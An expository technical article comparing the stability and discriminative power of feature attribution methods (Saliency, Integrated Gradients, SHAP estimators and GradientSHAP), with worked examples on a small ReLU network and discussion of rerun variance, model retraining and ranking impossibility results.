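# Stability and discriminative power of feature attributions: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Saliency

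## What the four explainers compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to that output. A lender might use one to see whether income or credit history contributed more to a refusal, and an eye specialist might use one to see which spots on a retinal scan contributed most to a network's diagnosis. The methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained model without changing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, reports dozens of methods from the last decade.

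An explainer (the method that computes the scores) has poor stability if its scores change when nothing important has changed, for example when someone runs the same program twice. It has poor discriminative power if its scores stay the same when something important has changed, for example when someone replaces the trained model's weights with random ones. The likelihood of either failure depends on how the explainer computes its scores, and Saliency, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and GradientSHAP do this differently.

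### Gradients, baselines and completeness

Here, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number. Many networks return several numbers, such as one per class for an image classifier or one per action for a reinforcement-learning agent (an agent that learns from reward), and the user picks which to explain. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any rule that takes an input and a function and returns d numbers, one per feature. This definition allows almost any rule, including one that always returns zeros, so useful methods come from adding requirements.

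Most of the four explainers use the gradient, which is the list of the output's partial derivatives with respect to each of the d features. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly while the other features stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

A gradient describes small changes at the input. To ask what a feature contributed to the output as a whole, one has to say what its absence would look like, and that is the job of the baseline x′: a reference input such as a black image, or a row of zeros. An attribution φ satisfies completeness when its scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

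φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. We can say how much x₁ contributed only after choosing what to compare it with.

A very small network is enough to compare the explainers:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The model has two inputs and one unit. The max(0, ·) is a ReLU, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 1), the output is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. At the baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the output is 0. The feature attributions must therefore sum to 2 if the attribution is complete.

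### Saliency

Saliency is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, usually in absolute value: Saliencyᵢ(x) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|. It needs one forward and one backward pass per example and no baseline, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* from Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch.

At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is 2, which is positive, so near that point f is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The gradient, and therefore the Saliency attribution, is (2, 1). The scores add up to 3, although the output rose by only 2. This mismatch is not an error, because Saliency measures the output's sensitivity per unit of each feature. A feature that records weight in grams therefore gets a score a thousand times smaller than the same feature in kilograms.

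The more serious complaint about Saliency is that it can give a score of zero to a feature that has already had its full effect on the output, a problem usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Saliency gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

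### Integrated Gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For feature i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is taken moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and multiplying it by the factor in front, the input minus the baseline, converts a rate of change into an amount. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the change in f between its ends. In the saturated function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in f.

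In the two-feature example:

1. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α).
2. The sum inside the ReLU is 2α + α − 1 = 3α − 1, which is positive only when α is above 1/3.
3. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) on the first third of the line and (2, 1) on the remaining two thirds.
4. The average gradient is ⅔ × (2, 1) = (4/3, 2/3), and since both features moved by 1, this is also the attribution.

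The scores add up to 2, as they should.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral on most of their networks. With m = 20 in the example, 14 of the 20 points lie beyond the bend, so IG comes out as (1.4, 0.7), which adds up to 2.1, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and to add points if the gap is too wide. This check takes little computation and catches the error in the example. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same baseline and m give the same answer each time.

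The baseline matters far more than the number of points. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), only x₂ differs between baseline and input. IG becomes (0, 1), giving all the credit to the feature that had the smaller share before. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁x₂, whose attribution at (1, 1) goes from (½, ½) to (0, 1) with the same change of baseline.

### Shapley values and their estimators

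SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players: let the players join one at a time, note how much each one adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to features. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

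φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With absent features set to the baseline, the example's four values of v are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 2. If x₁ joins first, it adds 1, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ joins first, it adds 0, and x₁ then adds 2. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a score of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. These scores also add up to 2.

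There are two ways to fill in an absent feature. The interventional version uses values from a background dataset regardless of the features that are present, while the conditional version averages only over cases that match the present features. Suppose half of the data sit at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). Under the conditional version, either feature determines the other, and the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5). Under the interventional version, the calculation includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, and the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional version, but approximate it by assuming that features are independent to make the computation tractable.

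The other difficulty is the amount of computation. There are 2^d sets, which is over a million at d = 20, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about that value of d. Three estimators reduce the computation in different ways.

KernelSHAP computes attributions by regression. It runs the model on a collection of feature sets, with the absent features filled in, and fits a linear function of which features are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every set, gives a set of size s the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size, and matches the outputs for the empty and full sets exactly. In the example, both one-feature sets have weight ½, and their outputs are 1 and 0. Fitting only these two sets would give the coefficients (1, 0), which sum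 to 1 instead of the required 2. Splitting the missing 1 evenly gives (1.5, 0.5). With many features, KernelSHAP samples the sets at random, so its output depends on the sample.

DeepSHAP works only on neural networks and is much faster. It goes backwards through the network, divides each component's change in output from the baseline by its change in input, and multiplies these ratios along the chain. In the example, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying by the weights 2 and 1 gives (4/3, 2/3), which matches IG but not the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, but the example is such a network, so the claim can't hold in general. Lundberg and Lee claim only an approximation. DeepSHAP is deterministic for a given set of baselines.

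TreeSHAP applies to ensembles of decision trees, not to neural networks. It uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact Shapley values without sampling, in time proportional to T·L·D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. It too requires a choice about how to handle absent features. One variant uses the splits the trees learned in training, the other uses a reference dataset, and the two give different scores when features are correlated.

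### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP has SHAP in its name and Integrated Gradients in its formula. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the underlying quantity as "expected gradients":

φᵢ(x) = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn at random from the data and over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The method is IG averaged over many baselines, with the integral estimated from random points. It uses many baselines because any single choice is arbitrary. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel can never receive credit. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on baselines for IG, describes how other researchers have addressed the same problem with specially built sets of baselines, or with references specific to their field, such as background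 events in particle physics.

Captum's GradientSHAP picks a random baseline and a random point between it and the input, takes the gradient at that point, and multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline. It repeats this and averages the results, using 5 draws by default. The user can also add noise to the input, but the default is none. The SHAP library's version defaults to 200 draws, and its documentation lists the sources of randomness as the choice of background example, the point on the path and any smoothing noise. Captum draws the path point from NumPy's random generator, so setting only PyTorch's seed does not make the attribution reproducible.

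With (0, 0) as the only baseline, a single draw in the example gives (2, 1) with probability 2/3, when the random point lies beyond the bend, and (0, 0) with probability 1/3. The long-run average is (4/3, 2/3), which matches IG. Completeness holds for this average, relative to the mean output over the baselines, so its attributions sum to 2, while those from a single draw sum to 3 or 0. The average of five draws can be (1.2, 0.6) or (1.6, 0.8), but it cannot equal (4/3, 2/3).

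More draws bring GradientSHAP closer to averaged IG, which generally differs from the Shapley values. If the baseline is (0, 0) or (1, 0) with equal probability, GradientSHAP tends to (2/3, 5/6), which ranks x₂ first, while the Shapley values are tied at (0.75, 0.75). According to Captum, the method approximates SHAP values only on the assumption that features are independent and the explanation model is linear, and linearity is a strong assumption for a neural network.

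The benefit of the extra baselines is less clear than the reason for using them. Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data using 18 benchmark measures, most of which track how the model's output changes when high-scored features are kept or removed. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of them, usually by less than 5%. Plain gradients did far worse than either and were close to random scores on several measures.

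| Explainer | What it computes | Random draws? | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient at the input | No | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on a line from one baseline | No | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Exact Shapley values | Average added output over all orders | No | (1.5, 0.5) |
| KernelSHAP | Weighted regression over feature sets | Yes, unless it covers every set | (1.5, 0.5) |
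| DeepSHAP | Ratios of changes, multiplied through the network | No, for fixed baselines | (4/3, 2/3) |
| TreeSHAP | Exact Shapley values of tree ensembles | No | Does not apply |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients at random points between the input and random baselines | Yes | (4/3, 2/3) on average |

### Disagreement without error

The three explainers give different answers for the same function and input, and each answer follows correctly from its explainer's definition. Saliency measures a rate, whereas IG and the Shapley values both divide the same total of 2 between x₁ and x₂, but along different paths. IG follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Shapley calculation averages the results from two paths along the edges of the square, one through (1, 0) and one through (0, 1). The function bends along the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. The diagonal meets this line at (1/3, 1/3) and the edge paths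 meet it at (1/2, 0) and (0, 1), so the three paths split the increase that follows differently.

IG and the Shapley values can differ only on nonlinear functions, because for a linear function with weights wᵢ both reduce to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Taimeskhanov and Garreau generalize this to smooth functions. They prove that any method that satisfies completeness and a few other common requirements equals the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder that they bound by the model's curvature.

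Formal requirements do not settle the choice between Shapley values and IG, because each method is unique under a different list of conditions. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions, one of which is that a feature's score must not fall when its contribution to every set rises or stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is the only method that follows a single path and treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies replacements with different conditions. The two methods can also disagree on simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives everything to x₁ and the Shapley values give each feature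 a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Explainers also disagree in this way in everyday practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named the problem. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the study, 21 had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. The study then compared six methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which holds seven features on each of several thousand criminal defendants. On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently disagreed with IG, while IG agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which fits the distinction between rates and amounts. For a neural network on the same data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Random draws can't explain much of this, because Krishna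 and colleagues ran the sampling-based methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), made agreement between explainers a training objective. This changes the model, so it doesn't show whether either explainer was right about the original one.

Agreement between explainers is separate from the stability of one explainer. For example, IG returns identical scores on every run, but those scores can still contradict KernelSHAP's every time.

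### Three sources of variation

With the baseline and the explained output held fixed, a single explainer's attribution A(θ, x, ω) depends on the model's trained weights θ, the input x, and the explainer's random draws ω. Varying each one gives a different experiment.

- Rerun stability: keep θ and x, draw ω again. Saliency and IG pass automatically, since they have no ω. GradientSHAP and sampled KernelSHAP may not.
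- Seed stability: keep x, and train the model again from another random seed, so that θ changes. The new network may predict equally well with different weights inside.
- Input stability: keep θ and move x slightly.

These are easy to mix up. If someone trains ten networks and explains each with five draws of GradientSHAP, the spread comes partly from the networks and partly from the draws, and they can't tell how much comes from each. A deterministic explainer solves this, as do enough draws to make the rerun spread negligible. A change of baseline belongs to none of the three, because it changes what the input is compared with.

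### Measures of agreement

All of these experiments measure how similar two attributions a and b are. Four similarity measures are in common use, and they can give very different impressions of the same pair.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / [d(d² − 1)], where δᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in a and b. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Every feature counts equally, which is a weakness for images, where thousands of pixels have scores near zero and their order means little.

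Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that a and b have in common, |top_k(a) ∩ top_k(b)| / k. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement and adopted it because their interviewees mostly look at the top five to ten features. Its lowest possible value depends on k. On COMPAS, which has seven features, they used k = 5. Any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

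Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the square root of Σaᵢ². It ignores overall scale but depends heavily on the largest scores and on signs. Two long vectors of independent, zero-mean Gaussian noise have a cosine near 0, but taking absolute values, as Saliency usually does, raises it to about 2/π, or 0.64.

In the two-feature example, IG and the Shapley values have a rank correlation of 1, a top-1 overlap of 1 and a cosine of 0.99. Saliency and IG have a cosine of exactly 1 because their attributions, (2, 1) and (4/3, 2/3), point in the same direction. Cosine ignores magnitude, so it doesn't reflect that the Saliency values add up to 3 and the IG values to 2. Comparing IG with baseline (0, 0) to IG with baseline (1, 0) gives a rank correlation of −1, a top-1 overlap of 0 and a cosine of 0.45.

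The coefficient of variation uses a batch of repeated attributions instead of a pair. For each feature, it is the standard deviation of the score across the repeats divided by the absolute value of the mean score, so a lower value means more stability. In the example, a single GradientSHAP draw has mean 1.33 and standard deviation 0.94 for x₁, which gives a coefficient of 0.71. For x₂, the mean and standard deviation are both half as large, so the coefficient is the same. This is the only one of the four measures that accounts for magnitude feature by feature. It becomes very large when a feature's mean score is close to zero, so the least important features can make the average over all features look very unstable.

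## Running the same explainer again on the same model

Rerun stability is the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because it can be tested by changing the explainer's random seed, without retraining the model or knowing which attributions are correct.

### Where the randomness comes from

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard implementation of KernelSHAP picks feature sets, often called coalitions. It groups the sets into layers, where layer i holds every set with i features present or i features absent. The program starts with layer 1, whose sets have the largest regression weights, and lists each layer in full until it switches to drawing at random from the remaining sets. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 sets, it lists the 30 sets in layer 1 and the 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 from the 32,526 sets in layers 3 to 7. The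 budget would have covered all 910 sets in layer 3, but the program lists a layer in full only if the layer carries enough weight. Two runs are therefore guaranteed to share only the 240 listed sets.

The background data that stand in for absent features are another source of randomness. A different sample of rows changes v(S) for many feature sets at once, so even a run that covers every set can give different attributions. Users may not know they are sampling. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, had to override a default in the SHAP library that silently samples 100 rows, without a seed, from any background with more than 100 rows.

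In GradientSHAP, the randomness comes from the baselines and path points.

### How many draws are enough

In the two-feature example with (0, 0) as the only baseline, a GradientSHAP draw gives (2, 1) with probability 2/3 and (0, 0) otherwise. If k of n draws land beyond the bend, the attribution is (k/n) × (2, 1). Averaging n independent draws reduces the standard deviation of x₁'s score from 0.94 to 0.94/√n.

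At Captum's default of five draws, the score of x₁ has a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.42. About one run in five gives x₁ a score of 0.8 or less, and about one in eight gives it 2. However, x₁ always scores twice as high as x₂, except in the one run in 243 where every draw lands before the bend and both features score zero. Any two other runs have a rank correlation of 1 and a cosine similarity of 1, so a rank-based test would show perfect stability even though the coefficient of variation is 32%.

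Repeated runs can also disagree about which feature ranks first. Suppose (1, 0) is a second baseline, as likely as the first. A draw now gives (2, 1) with probability 1/3, (0, 1) with probability 1/2 and (0, 0) with probability 1/6. The long-run average is (2/3, 5/6), so x₂ should rank narrowly ahead of x₁, but small samples often reverse the order.

| Draws | Standard deviation of x₁'s score (one baseline) | Coefficient of variation (one baseline) | Runs that wrongly put x₁ first (two baselines) |
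|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 32% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.13 | 10% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 3% | under 0.01% |

The SHAP library's default of 200 draws looks adequate here, but Captum's default of five looks too low. Captum also recommends supplying more than one baseline, which increases the spread to be averaged out over those five draws. Its KernelSHAP default is low too. The function signature in the *KernelShap* documentation sets 25 model evaluations, although the description in the source code says 50. Kelodjou and colleagues give the recommended budget for the original implementation as 2,048 plus twice the number of features.

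Taking more samples does not stabilize the order of two tied features. With the same two baselines, the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.75). Suppose an explainer evaluates every feature set but uses 100 background rows drawn from a population that is half (0, 0) and half (1, 0). If a share q of the sampled rows is (0, 0), the scores are (1.5q, 1 − 0.5q). Their standard deviations are only 0.075 and 0.025, but any imbalance in the sample puts one feature ahead, and two runs give opposite orders about 42% of the time. With 1,600 rows, the scores vary little between runs, but either feature is still equally likely to come first.

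### How often the top features change

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, reported early evidence that the random seed affects explanations in practice. They tested several explainers, though not SHAP, on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four image classifiers all labelled correctly. LIME, which greys out random patches of an image and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, produced heatmaps that changed with the seed on all four classifiers. So did Meaningful-Perturbation, which learns a blurring mask from a random starting point. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, produced maps that depended on the number of copies.

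Bansal and colleagues also tested how much each setting affects an explainer's accuracy. Their insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the highest-scored pixels appear on a blank image. Changing the number of patches in LIME moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. That ratio probably understates the seed's effect on a single explanation, because they averaged over all 1,735 images before measuring the spread. Averaging over that many images shrinks independent seed noise about 42-fold but leaves the systematic effect of a setting intact. An explainer can therefore have a steady benchmark score and still give a user a different explanation of the same image on each run.

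The most detailed evidence on SHAP comes from Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They define explanation multiplicity as one procedure producing several valid but substantially different explanations of the same case. They used five types of model and four tabular datasets, two on credit risk, one on diabetes and one on income. They ran SHAP on every test case with five background samples of 100 rows, giving ten pairs of runs to compare. For each pair, they measured the straight-line distance between the attributions and the overlap between their top three features. They set a threshold for each measure using simulated random attributions.

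The share of pairs above the distance threshold rounds to zero on every dataset. With a transformer built for tables, the share above the threshold for the top three features ranges from 24% on the income data to 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, but much of the contrast comes from the thresholds. The top-three threshold is lower than the smallest possible change, so 49% is the share of pairs whose top three differ at all. The distance threshold is about 0.125 on the same data, more than ten times the average distance between one run and a calculation on the full background.

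Counting how often the leading feature changes requires no threshold and is more informative. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differs between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, and 67.7% of the 9,000 test borrowers get more than one leading feature over five runs. The leading feature differs in only 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, both much smaller datasets. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many scores on Give Me Some Credit are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them, as in the tied example above. They say this explanation is consistent with their data but do not claim to have established the cause.

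An explanation can vary between runs even when the prediction is confident. The transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs of the explainer, six features appeared in that applicant's top three, none of them in more than three runs, and the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

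The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of sampling the background from that of sampling feature sets. German Credit's 16 features form 65,536 sets. KernelSHAP could use 1,024 of them, and the seed did not control which ones. The other datasets have ten features or fewer, so the budget covers every set and the background is the likely cause of the disagreement. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows of Diabetes as the background, the disagreement rounded to zero. With all 790 rows of German Credit, about 9% to 13% of comparisons on the two neural networks still had different top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons that differed from 49% to 19%.

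Running SHAP only once is still the normal practice, partly because it is slow. A single pass over the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics card.

### Spread from other sources

Repeated attributions can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the explainer's draws. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, treat each feature's score as a distribution. They resample the data with replacement, refit the model, recompute SHAP, and repeat. They then rank features by

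RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, m is the median of its nonzero scores and s is the standard deviation. A high value needs a feature that is active, strong and steady. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which 10 were informative, 1,000 repetitions placed eight informative features in the top 12. Ten repetitions did the same, although the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th place to 317th. A single SHAP run gave the most informative feature a score of zero.

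That is a good argument against relying on one fitted model, but it isn't evidence that scores change when the explainer is rerun on the same model, because every repetition refits the model. Xiang and colleagues used tree ensembles in this simulation and based their estimate of the computation needed on TreeSHAP, which has no sampling step. Their case for using few repetitions is also doubtful, because their proof that a feature's total score is roughly Gaussian assumes that its scores on different cases vary independently, yet all the cases in one repetition share the same fitted model.

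Xie and Al-Moubayed report results over ten random draws, but they did not rerun SHAP for each draw. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of features. They then trained a classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from those features and used SHAP to score each feature. To test the scores, they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" moved. Each of the ten seeds selected 20 of 116 candidate features for the comparison, while the SHAP scores stayed the same.

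With a linear classifier, the rank correlation between the magnitudes of SHAP scores and measured effects averaged 0.26 over the ten draws of features, with a standard deviation of 0.18. One analysis using a single draw gave −0.08, and using all 116 features gave 0.24. The same repeatable attribution looked useless or moderately informative depending on which features the evaluation sampled. Anyone who compares explainers needs to control this sampling randomness too.

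### Reducing the variance and checking convergence

More draws always reduce the spread, but halving it takes four times as many. Spacing the draws out can reduce it further without adding draws. In the one-baseline example, we can divide the path into five equal stretches and draw one random point from each. Only the stretch from 0.2 to 0.4 contains the bend, so only that draw can land on either side of it. The average score for x₁ stays correct, and its standard deviation falls from 0.42 to 0.19, which would take 25 independent draws to match.

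Kelodjou and colleagues apply a similar idea to KernelSHAP. Their variant, ST-SHAP, lists as many complete layers as the budget allows and samples only from the next one. With 15 features and 1,200 sets, it lists all of layer 3 and draws 50 sets from layer 4. If the budget ends exactly at a layer boundary, no random sampling is left. They tested it on eight datasets by explaining each case 20 times, keeping four features each time, and dividing the number of features that appeared in every run by the number that appeared in any. This measure is strict, since one run that swaps one feature lowers it from 1 to 0.6. ST-SHAP scored 1 at every layer boundary and was generally more stable than KernelSHAP in between. However, the number of sets needed to reach a boundary grows quickly with the number of features. The third boundary comes at 754 sets with 13 features and at 61,826 with the 57 features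 of a spam dataset.

Choosing the background rows more carefully has had mixed results. Hwang and colleagues tried a method called compress then explain, which picks 100 rows that together resemble the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but disagreement rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes.

To decide when to stop sampling, a user of GradientSHAP can estimate each score's error from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of the individual draws by √n. With KernelSHAP, the user needs to repeat the run with different seeds. Five runs give the standard deviation only to within about 35%, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it well. If the ranking matters, it is more useful to check the difference between two features' scores, because features share the same draws and their errors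 may cancel. In the one-baseline example, the order of the two features is certain even though both scores are uncertain.

Captum's GradientSHAP can also return a convergence delta, which measures how far the attributions are from satisfying completeness. A large delta is a sign that the run needs more draws, but a small one is weaker evidence that it has enough, because errors can cancel out. With the two baselines above, the mean change in output is 1.5, and four draws can produce attributions of (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1). Both sum to exactly 1.5 but rank the features in opposite orders. The check is uninformative for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the attributions to sum to the correct total however few sets it uses.

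### Perfect agreement on a wrong answer

Saliency and fixed-step IG are deterministic, so they pass every rerun test. This is no evidence that their scores are correct, because a program that gives every feature a score of zero would pass too. Finding faults in deterministic explainers requires other tests, such as checking whether the scores change when the model does.

Reruns measure sampling variance, the spread of an explainer's scores around their long-run average, but not bias, the distance between that average and the quantity the user wanted. In the example, suppose IG uses only two steps, at the midpoint and the end of the path. Both points lie beyond the bend, so every run returns (2, 1), 50% above the correct (4/3, 2/3).

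A small bias can still be worth accepting. With 20 steps, IG's error for x₁ is only 0.07, and it is the same on every run. GradientSHAP with the same baseline has no bias, but it needs 200 draws to make its typical error that small.

Extra steps remove this kind of bias, but not the effect of a badly chosen baseline. With (1, 0) as the baseline, IG gives (0, 1) for any number of steps, and this attribution passes the completeness check.

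KernelSHAP can also be made stable by accepting some bias. Kelodjou and colleagues propose using only layer 1, which is fast and deterministic. For each feature, the method averages the change in output from adding it alone to the baseline and the change from removing it from the full input. It then shifts all the scores by the same amount so that they sum to the correct total. Suppose a model has four features but computes x₁x₂x₃, ignoring the fourth. For an input of all ones and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Layer 1 gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125), so the ignored feature gets a negative score in every run.

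On real data, the loss of accuracy varies. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 scores with exact SHAP values. The two were almost the same for models of Boston house prices, but for a random forest on credit-card data, the layer-1 scores explained on average only 2% of the variance in the exact values, hardly better than giving every feature the same score.

When Hwang and colleagues replaced randomly sampled background rows with 100 cluster centres, run-to-run variation nearly disappeared. But on a decision tree for Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those of the full-background calculation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly sampled rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because the cluster centres define a different background and therefore different Shapley values. For a user who wanted the comparison with the actual training data,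 random sampling was much closer, although it was less stable.

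## Retraining the model with a different seed

Testing seed stability means retraining the model with a different random seed and explaining the same input again. The seed usually controls the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and which units dropout randomly switches off during training.

Two training runs often produce networks that are about equally accurate but have different weights. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of it: how many near-best models exist, how often they make different predictions, and whether they base the same prediction on different features. For the third, the paper compares attributions only where two models predict the same class.

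One study trained pools of 100 networks, varying the initial weights, the data order or the dropout while holding the other two fixed. Varying the initial weights often left fewer near-best models, but their predictions disagreed more. On tabular data, their top features also generally overlapped least, while on images the overlap depended less on which source of randomness varied. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their attributions differ, and a seed study needs to state which sources of randomness the seed changed.

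### Two identical features

Suppose a dataset records one measurement twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every row, and the target is that same measurement. The linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG and the interventional Shapley values both equal (w₁, w₂). Models with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) therefore make the same predictions on all the data but have different attributions.

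The initial weights determine which of these models training reaches. Because the features are identical, gradient descent on the squared error moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

As in the earlier example, conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between identical features, whatever the weights are. This makes them perfectly stable across seeds, but x₂ gets half the credit even in the model with weights (1, 0), which doesn't use it. If the features are Gaussian with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation ρ below 1, the two conditional scores at (1, 1) differ by (1 − ρ)(w₁ − w₂). At ρ = 0.95, this difference is a twentieth of the difference between the interventional scores, but the feature with the larger weight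 still gets the higher score.

Gradients are even less constrained in classifiers, because many different output functions give the same labels. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any two-class classifier there is another with identical labels whose gradients match those of an almost arbitrary function, except near the decision boundary. They build it by adding a constant to the arbitrary function in each region to give it the right sign. Large differences also arise in ordinary training. On the German Credit dataset, models of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

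### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about feature rankings. They give each feature j an overall importance φⱼ(f) in a model f, such as its mean absolute SHAP value over a test set, and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
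- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG.

The theorem has one premise, called the Rashomon property, which is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one possible model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must order the two features, say j above k. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including the one in which k scores higher. To be faithful to that model, it must place k above j, which is a contradiction.

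Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so the remaining question is when its premise holds. They derive the premise from symmetry. If swapping features j and k leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping those two inputs in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged. If training also treats the features alike, and exact ties don't occur, each feature scores higher than the other half the time.

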